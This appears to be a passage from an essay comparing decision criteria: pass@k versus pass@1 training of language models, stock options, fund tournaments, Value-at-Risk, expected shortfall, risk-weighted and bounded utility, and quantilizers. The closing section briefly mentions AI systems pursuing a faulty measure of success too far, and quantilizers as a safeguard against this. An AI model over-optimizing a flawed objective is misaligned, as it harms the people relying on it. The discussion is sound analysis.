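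They also measured the effect in five complete training runs. In each, they trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on pass@8 for 500 steps, then had it answer 500 new problems 32 times each. Pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, but pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. If people used the model once on each of a million similar problems, they would get about 24,000 more wrong answers than before.

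Ordinary training can improve a model's average attempt while making the best of many attempts worse. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a coding model and scored each program by the share of tests it passed. Before training, a single program scored 0.317 on average and the best of 128 scored 0.710. Ordinary training raised the single score to about 0.40 but lowered the best of 128 to between 0.69 and 0.70, depending on the version, because the model's programs had become more alike. Training on max@k, the expected best score among k attempts, raised both scores, to 0.370 and 0.718, though the single score rose less than it did with ordinary training.

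Changing the target partway through training may avoid the trade-off. Walder and Karkhanis trained a model for eight attempts, then switched to one attempt after 1,500 steps. The model ended up better at every number of attempts above one, with no loss on single answers. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar result on two benchmarks. Single-answer accuracy averaged 64.4% when pass@1 training followed pass@k training, 63.7% with pass@1 training alone and 63.0% with pass@k training alone. The differences are small, but they suggest that a high-percentile target can help a model explore even when the final aim is one reliable answer.

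The choice of hard problems also seems to matter. *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1* (2026) separates problems that a model gets wrong in one attempt but can solve with repeated sampling from those it gets wrong on every attempt. Filling a small training budget with failed problems, without checking whether the model could ever solve them, lowered pass@1.

### Searching and acting

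A search for a proof meets the chemist's conditions almost perfectly. A proof-checking program can verify each attempt, and a failed proof wastes some computing time but nobody has to use it. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026) describes scientific discovery in the same way. The goal is one solution that beats the best known result, so the average quality of the attempts doesn't matter, and the model doesn't need to perform reliably afterward. Training to raise the average could even lead the model to produce safe solutions that score well but don't beat the best known result.

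When a model writes programs, whether only the best attempt counts depends on how they are run. If the model writes fifty programs and a developer tests them on a copy of a database, she can delete the 49 that fail. If the model runs its first attempt on the real database, that attempt may delete the customers' records, and the other 49 programs won't help. The same is true of sending a payment or steering a car. In these cases the quality of a single attempt matters, and pass@8 training may have lowered it.

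Barakat and colleagues list more everyday reasons to care about the quality of a single answer. A user may not want to wait or pay for several attempts, and many questions have no reliable checker. A model trained to succeed in at least one of many attempts can therefore be the wrong choice even for ordinary questions, where a mistake does little damage.

### When somebody else keeps the failures

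The chemist owns all 69 batches, so she bears the losses from the bad ones herself. Some people's pay rewards good results in the same way but leaves the losses with others, who may never have agreed to the risk. These people can treat failures as minor and easy to discard, but those who bear the losses cannot.

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy a share in her company at a fixed price. Suppose the share price is $100 and her option lets her buy at that price. A safe plan will raise the share price to $105, while a risky plan has an even chance of raising it to $130 or lowering it to $60. The safe plan is better for shareholders on average, because the average share price under the risky plan is only $95. But her option pays $5 under the safe plan and an average of $15 under the risky one, because it pays $30 if the risky plan succeeds and nothing if it fails.

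Options don't necessarily make executives take more risk. An executive who dislikes risk may already have much of her wealth tied to the company, and more options tie up more of it. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How Do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, point out that theory alone can't settle the question for risk-averse executives. Comparing companies can't settle it either, because those that want more risk may grant more options. Shue and Townsend therefore used multi-year pay plans, whose features determine when a large increase in new options arrives, so the timing is less likely to reflect what the company needs that year. They found that a 10% increase in new options raised the volatility of the company's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%.

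Shue and Townsend report that most of the extra risk came from borrowing. Borrowing matters because shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but don't have to repay the company's debts. Suppose a company has $100 million and owes $95 million. If it closes now, shareholders keep $5 million. If it instead takes a gamble with a 10% chance of turning the $100 million into $200 million and a 90% chance of turning it into $50 million, it ends up with $65 million on average. Yet the shareholders' average share rises to $10.5 million, because they collect the gain if the gamble works and lose only their $5 million if it doesn't. The lenders' average repayment falls from $95 million to $54.5 million.

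Shue and Townsend measured the volatility of share prices, and volatility alone doesn't show that anyone was worse off. Chicago Booth's *Should you give your CEO stock options?*, an article about an early draft of the study, describes the added risk as moderate and perhaps welcome. If executives are more cautious than their shareholders would like, options may correct that. This argument is convincing for shareholders, who can diversify, but less so for lenders and employees.

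Tournaments create a similar incentive. If 69 equally good fund managers compete for a prize that goes only to the best, each has to beat the best result among the other 68, which is more likely than not to be near or above the 99th percentile. Most people's own τ is around 0.4, but such a contest can push even a cautious manager towards long shots. An investor with money in all 69 funds still gets the funds' average return.

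The incentive is strongest for a manager who has fallen behind. Suppose she trails the leader by 10 percentage points at mid-year, and the difference between their second-half returns has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points. She has a 2.3% chance of catching up. If she takes enough risk to raise the standard deviation to 15 points, her chance rises to 25%, or to 21% if the extra risk also lowers her expected return by 2 points.

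In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) looked for this behaviour in 334 growth-oriented mutual funds between 1976 and 1991. They split each year in two and compared the volatility of the funds' returns in each part. Funds likely to end the year as losers raised their volatility more than funds likely to end it as winners.

Later work has not settled whether this is a general pattern. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) reports that Busse (2001) found no evidence that funds increased their risk. The 2024 paper uses daily returns, which measure risk over a few months more precisely than the monthly data in most earlier studies. It found that funds leading at the end of June reduced their risk relative to those in the middle. This is consistent with a tournament, since leaders have a position to protect, but it doesn't show that losing funds take more risk.

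In Basak's model, where managers can't sell short (borrow shares and sell them, hoping the price will fall), tournament incentives lead the mid-year winners to choose more volatile portfolios than the losers. Finding no extra risk among losers therefore doesn't rule out a tournament. But if either pattern can be evidence of a tournament, neither is strong evidence by itself.

The evidence for an effect is stronger for option pay than for a fund's mid-year rank, because the pay plans make some of that pay vary for reasons unrelated to how the company is doing. A fund's mid-year rank depends partly on how much risk the fund took in the first half of the year, and unusually high or low risk tends to return to normal in the second half even if the manager never looks at the rankings.

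## Other criteria and what each one repairs

Someone who rejects the 99th-percentile rule still needs a way to choose among three options. Option A pays $100 for certain. Option B has a 2% chance of paying $101 and otherwise loses $1,000,000. Option C has a 0.9% chance of paying $1 billion and otherwise pays $99. The 99th-percentile rule picks B because it ignores the likely loss, and it undervalues C because the chance of the billion is just below 1%. Most other criteria correct only one of these mistakes, and several introduce new ones.

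### Low percentiles

The smallest change is to keep the rule and lower τ. At the 5th percentile, A is worth $100, C is worth $99 and B is worth −$1,000,000, so the agent takes A. Banks express the same percentile as a loss. If X is the profit on an investment, its 95% Value-at-Risk is

VaR = −Q₀.₀₅(X),

which is the loss that the bank has at most a 5% chance of exceeding.

Choosing by a low percentile avoids B but ignores good outcomes instead. If C had a 94% chance of paying the billion, its 5th percentile would still be $99, and the agent would turn it down to avoid losing a dollar.

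Roy's safety-first principle picks the option with the smallest chance of ending below a minimum, d. For normally distributed outcomes, that is the option with the highest value of (μ − d)/σ, the number of standard deviations between the average and the minimum. If the agent needs $100, she takes A. If she needs $101, A is certain to leave her short, C has a 99.1% chance of doing so and B has a 98% chance, so the principle picks B. It is cautious only when some option is likely to reach the minimum. It also treats being $1 short as just as bad as being $1 million short.

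Value-at-Risk can discourage a lender from spreading its risks. Suppose a bank lends $100 to each of two borrowers. Each has an independent 4% chance of defaulting, in which case the bank loses the whole loan. Each loan alone has a 95% Value-at-Risk of zero, because its 4% chance of a loss is less than 5%. But the chance that at least one borrower defaults is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84%, so the pair has a Value-at-Risk of $100. If the bank lends all $200 to one borrower, the Value-at-Risk is zero again, although the chance of losing everything rises from 0.16% to 4%.

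A measure of risk is subadditive if the risk of a combination of positions is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) made this one of four properties a measure should have. The others are that a position that always pays more is never riskier, that doubling a position doubles its risk, and that adding a sure amount of money reduces the risk by that amount. Value-at-Risk has these three but isn't subadditive.

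*Subadditivity re–examined* defends Value-at-Risk, finding in theory and in simulations that it is subadditive in most practical applications. With normally distributed profits, for example, subadditivity always holds, because the standard deviation of a total is never greater than the sum of the separate standard deviations. Loans that rarely default but lose a lot when they do are an exception, and an important one for banks.

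The defence also doesn't address a second fault. A 4% chance of losing $100 and a 4% chance of losing $1 million both have a 95% Value-at-Risk of zero, so a bank that looks only at this figure can't tell how bad its worst cases are.

### Averages of the worst or best outcomes

Expected shortfall measures the size of the losses that Value-at-Risk leaves out. At the 95% level, it is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases:

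ES = −(1/0.05) × ∫ Qₜ(X) dt, for t from 0 to 0.05.

For a single $100 loan, the worst 5% of cases consist of the 4% in which the borrower defaults and another 1% in which the bank loses nothing, so the average loss across that 5% is $80.

| Loans | Chance of any loss | 95% Value-at-Risk | Expected shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 to one borrower | 4% | $0 | $80 |
| $100 to each of two borrowers | 7.84% | $100 | $103.20 |
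| $200 to one borrower | 4% | $0 | $160 |

Expected shortfall now favours splitting the money, and the single loan's expected shortfall would rise to $800,000 if the loan were for $1 million. Expected shortfall is subadditive in general. But an agent who judges prospects only by their worst 5% still ignores good outcomes. She chooses A, and would even if C had a 94% chance of paying the billion.

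An optimist can average the best outcomes instead. The upper superquantile at level τ is

(1/(1 − τ)) × ∫ Qₜ(X) dt, for t from τ to 1,

so at τ = 0.99 it is the average of the best 1% of outcomes. Burgh and Melo (2025), in *Censored Beliefs and Wishful Thinking*, derive this criterion from a model of self-deception. Their agent chooses what to believe as well as what to do, and she enjoys expecting good things. She starts with accurate probabilities and can multiply the probability of any outcome by up to 1/(1 − τ) at no cost, but can't go beyond that limit.

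At τ = 0.99, she can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 100. She does this for the best 1% of outcomes, which brings their total probability to 1, and treats everything else as impossible. Her expected utility is then the average utility of the best 1% of outcomes. In B, she believes she is certain to get the $101. In C, she believes she has a 90% chance of the billion dollars and a 10% chance of $99, so she values C at about $900 million and chooses it.

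The superquantile avoids the 99th percentile's sudden jumps. Raising the chance of C's prize from 0.9% to 1% increases the superquantile from $900 million to $1 billion, whereas the percentile jumps from $99 to $1 billion. The superquantile also takes into account how large the best outcomes are. Burgh and Melo give an example in which two actions have the same average, −0.33, but one has a longer upper tail. The 80th percentile is slightly higher for the action with the shorter tail (0.122 against 0.106), while the superquantile at the same level is higher for the one with the longer tail (0.404 against 0.230).

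However, it doesn't guard against disasters. If C isn't available, the agent takes B over A, because the million-dollar loss lies outside the best 1% of cases and she has persuaded herself that it can't happen. She would do the same if B's loss were a billion dollars or her life.

The upper superquantile is in some ways worse than the percentile. For normally distributed outcomes it equals μ + 2.67σ, compared with μ + 2.33σ for the 99th percentile, so the agent favours risk even more strongly. She also loses her protection against long shots. The 99th-percentile maximiser won't buy a single $2 lottery ticket with a 1 in 300 million chance of $20 million, but the superquantile maximiser gives the jackpot 100 times its usual weight, values the ticket at $6.67 and buys it. For the same reason, she gives in to Pascal's mugger sooner than someone who maximises the average outcome.

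Burgh and Melo describe choosing this way as a bias that might explain why firms enter markets where they lose money on average, and they don't recommend it. If a firm's profit is normally distributed with mean −k and standard deviation σ, an owner with τ = 0.99 enters whenever k is less than 2.67σ.

### The mean of several percentiles

If one percentile leaves out too much, an agent could average several. Armstrong first suggested the mean of the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, and then a general version that divides the distribution into n equal parts:

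(Q₁/ₙ + Q₂/ₙ + … + Q₍ₙ₋₁₎/ₙ) / (n − 1).

With quartiles, A is worth $100, C is worth $99 and B is worth −$1,000,000. At n = 100, the formula averages the 1st to the 99th percentiles. B's outcome is $101 at two of those 99 percentiles, but its average is still about −$980,000, so the agent takes A.

The thresholds remain, though each has a smaller effect. With quartiles, the agent ignores any disaster with a probability below 25%, and at n = 100 she ignores those below 1%. She also ignores C's prize until n reaches 112, when the highest quantile in the formula falls within the top 0.9% of outcomes and C's value jumps from $99 to about $9 million.

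Armstrong asked whether the formula approaches the ordinary average as n grows. The commenter gjm showed that it does, whenever the average exists, because the sum approximates the area under the quantile function and that area is the average. Armstrong acknowledged that for large enough n the agent pays Pascal's mugger, which the median was supposed to prevent. If the mugger's promise has a one-in-a-million chance of coming true, the agent can end up paying once n exceeds a million.

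Lumifer asked what standard distinguishes a good compromise from a bad one. Houshalter answered that the choice was somewhat subjective. That may be true, but it is an awkward answer when changing n from 100 to 112 changes the choice from A to C. Averaging percentiles also gives up the main attraction of using a single percentile, because the agent now has to know how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order.

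### Risk-weighted expected utility

Risk-weighted expected utility lets an agent give more weight to some parts of the distribution without leaving any part out. List a prospect's outcomes from worst to best, x₁ to xₙ, with utilities u₁ to uₙ. The prospect's value is then

u₁ + R(P(X ≥ x₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + … + R(P(X ≥ xₙ)) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome, because the agent is sure of doing at least that well. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by R(p), where p is her chance of getting at least the better outcome. R(0) is 0 and R(1) is 1. If R(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

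Pettigrew illustrates risk weighting with a birdwatcher who is equally pleased by every new species she sees. One reserve is certain to show her 49 new species, while another has an even chance of showing her 100 or none. The second reserve's risk-weighted value is 100 × R(0.5). With R(p) = p^1.5, this is about 35, which is less than 49, so she goes to the first reserve. She is cautious whenever R bends upwards, as it does here, and seeks risk when it bends downwards.

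Choosing by a single percentile is the extreme case in which R is a step function. If R jumps from 0 to 1 at a probability of 1%, the formula returns the utility of the 99th-percentile value, because an improvement counts in full if she has at least a 1% chance of it and not at all otherwise. In B, she starts at −$1,000,000 and adds the full $1,000,101. In C, she starts at $99 and adds nothing, because the chance of the billion is only 0.9%.

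Most of the criteria so far come from other shapes of R. In the table, utility equals dollars, so A is always worth $100.

| Criterion | R(p) | Value of B | Value of C | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99th percentile | 0 below 1%, then 1 | $101 | $99 | B |
| 5th percentile | 0 below 95%, then 1 | −$1,000,000 | $99 | A |
| Average of the worst 5% | 0 up to 95%, then a straight line to 1 | −$1,000,000 | $99 | A |
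| Average of the best 1% | 100p up to 1%, then 1 | $101 | about $900 million | C |
| Average | p | −$979,998 | about $9 million | C |
| Mild caution | p^1.2 | −$990,853 | about $3.5 million | C |

Finance calls the same family distortion risk measures, as *Distortion Risk Measures and Elicitability* (2014) sets out. The weighting there usually applies to losses, so a curve that would bend upwards for gains bends downwards. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) explains that Value-at-Risk isn't coherent because its curve is a step, which lacks the required downward bend. The curve for expected shortfall has this bend.

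Buchak defends risk-weighted expected utility as an account of how to choose means to one's ends. On this account, every possible improvement should count for something. She requires R to be continuous and strictly increasing, which excludes both the percentile rules and averages of extreme outcomes. These conditions also rule out indifference between B and B*, the version of B with a 98% chance of winning. An agent with a suitable R could still prefer B to A, but only if she gave a 2% chance more than 99.9999% of the weight she gives a certainty.

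A percentile maximiser might try to meet Buchak's requirement while still putting her percentile first. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, allows R to become infinite. If R becomes infinite at a probability of one half, the agent ranks prospects by their medians and considers other outcomes only when the medians are equal. Easwaran calls this a "maximedian" rule. The same construction could put the infinite weight at 1%. The agent would then prefer B* to B, but not if B* cost a cent more, because a difference at her chosen percentile still outweighs any finite difference elsewhere.

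Risk-weighted expected utility can also explain the Allais choices, which no single percentile can. With R(p) = p^1.2 and utility equal to dollars, the agent values the gamble in the first choice at $2,398, so she takes the certain $2,400. In the second choice, she values a 34% chance of $2,400 at $658 and a 33% chance of $2,500 at $661, so she takes the second.

However, she still violates independence and can still want to abandon her plans. Suppose she has taken the certain $2,400 and the organiser then announces that the ticket is one of the first 34. The gamble now has a 33 in 34 chance of paying $2,500, which she values at $2,412, so she wants to switch. If the ticket were any other number, both options would pay $2,400. She therefore knew in advance that she would not regret switching whatever the announcement, but she still preferred not to switch.

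The theory also doesn't stop Pascal's mugger. An agent with R(p) = p^1.2 treats a one-in-a-million chance as about one in 16 million, and the mugger can make up for that by promising 16 times as much. Only a limit on utility, or an R that gives small probabilities no weight, would stop him.

### Concave and bounded utility

Expected utility keeps the independence axiom, so the agent never has this reason to abandon her plans. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) says that in the rank-dependent theory, R expresses an attitude to risk and u an attitude to wealth. In expected utility, u must express both.

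A concave utility function, for which each extra dollar matters less than the last, makes an agent cautious but doesn't always stop her from taking long shots. Logarithmic utility, which leads to the Kelly rule, has no upper limit. Suppose a mugger asks for 1% of her wealth and has a one-in-a-million chance of keeping his promise. She refuses unless he promises to multiply her wealth by a number with more than 4,000 digits, but he can name such a number.

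A bounded function removes this problem. One example is u(x) = 1 − e^(−αx), which never exceeds 1 and which Thornley and MacAskill recommend for AI systems. At α = 0.01, the function is almost flat beyond $500, and the agent takes A. She switches to C when α is below about 0.009. At α = 0.00001, the function levels off only after several hundred thousand dollars, and she clearly prefers C. She rejects B at all these values of α because losing a million dollars matters far more to her than gaining one dollar.

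However, this function has no lower bound. A mugger who can't tempt her with a promise can still threaten her with a loss large enough to make her pay. To refuse him every time, she also needs a limit on how bad an outcome can be. But an agent who already expects an outcome near that limit has little left to lose and may accept terrible risks.

A commenter pointed out that a higher upper bound resolves Houshalter's example of the 1,000 lives. But Houshalter had already argued in *Against Expected Utility* that raising the bound only postpones the problem, since the agent might be in a world where every stake is a thousand times larger.

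The same commenter accepted this but thought caution is right when the stakes are large enough. He asked Houshalter to choose between a guaranteed flourishing civilisation with an unimaginably large number of happy lives, and a gamble with a 99% chance of an incomparably larger one and a 1% chance of extinction. Houshalter favoured the gamble but was not certain.

That answer is hard to combine with refusing the mugger. As with Carlsmith's coin tosses, an agent who accepts independence and always makes such an exchange has less than a one-in-a-million chance of an enormous prize after about 1,375 exchanges. Houshalter can stop along the way because he rejects independence. Someone who accepts independence has to think that beyond some size, a larger prize is no longer worth a 1% risk, and a bounded utility function sets that size.

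A suitable bounded utility function repairs more than any other criterion here. It depends on every outcome, satisfies strict dominance, changes smoothly with probability and keeps plans consistent. But the agent must decide how much better one outcome is than another and where her utility levels off, and A and C show how much can depend on that decision.

### A percentile as a limit

A percentile can also restrict the options while something else does the choosing. For example, an investor might

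maximise E[X], subject to Q₀.₀₅(X) ≥ 0.

She chooses the prospect with the highest average among those with at least a 95% chance of not losing money. B fails this test, A and C pass, and she chooses C because its average is higher. If she raises the minimum outcome from $0 to $100, only A passes.

The limit rules out B without making her ignore C's prize. Maximising the 5th percentile doesn't achieve both, and neither does maximising the 99th. But the limit still has a sharp cutoff at 5%, so she must reject a prospect with a 5.1% chance of losing one dollar, even if it otherwise pays a billion, while the limit allows one with a 4.9% chance of losing a million.

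She then has to rely on her average to account for losses the limit misses. This works only if the person choosing bears the losses. A trader whose bonus depends on gains could meet the same limit by selling insurance against rare events. He would collect small payments most of the time and leave his bank with a 4% chance of an enormous loss. An expected-shortfall limit is harder to evade because it takes the size of the loss into account, but it still allows very rare disasters. If the average loss in the worst 5% of cases must not exceed $1 million, he can take a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $500 million.

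Putting the limit on a high percentile instead would be dangerous. If the investor required at least a 1% chance of receiving $101, she would exclude A and C and have to take B. Someone who likes long shots could more safely maximise the 99th percentile among prospects that pass a test on their losses. The investor would then take A, because B fails the test and C's 99th percentile is only $99.

### Quantilizers

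A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might plausibly take. It ranks these actions by expected utility or some other measure, then picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. Despite its name, it doesn't maximise a percentile of outcomes. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed it for AI systems that might pursue a faulty measure of success too far.

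Suppose the base distribution gives A, B and C equal chances, and a quantilizer ranks them by their averages. With q = 2/3, it picks C or A with equal probability. If it ranked them by the 99th percentile, it would pick B or A. So a quantilizer makes the top-ranked prospect less than certain to be chosen, but it doesn't repair a bad way of evaluating prospects.

A quantilizer limits risk by making no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. If 1 in 1,000 base actions would cause a disaster that the ranking fails to detect, a quantilizer with q = 1% has at most a 10% chance of causing it, while a system that always picks the top action might be certain to cause it. The wishful thinker of Burgh and Melo also multiplies probabilities by at most a fixed factor, but she does this to outcomes, which she can't control, whereas a quantilizer does it to its own actions.

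This protection weakens when the system acts repeatedly. If each choice independently carries a 10% chance of disaster, at least one disaster is more likely than not after seven choices. A larger q lowers the risk in each choice, but the system picks more often from actions that are no better than ordinary.
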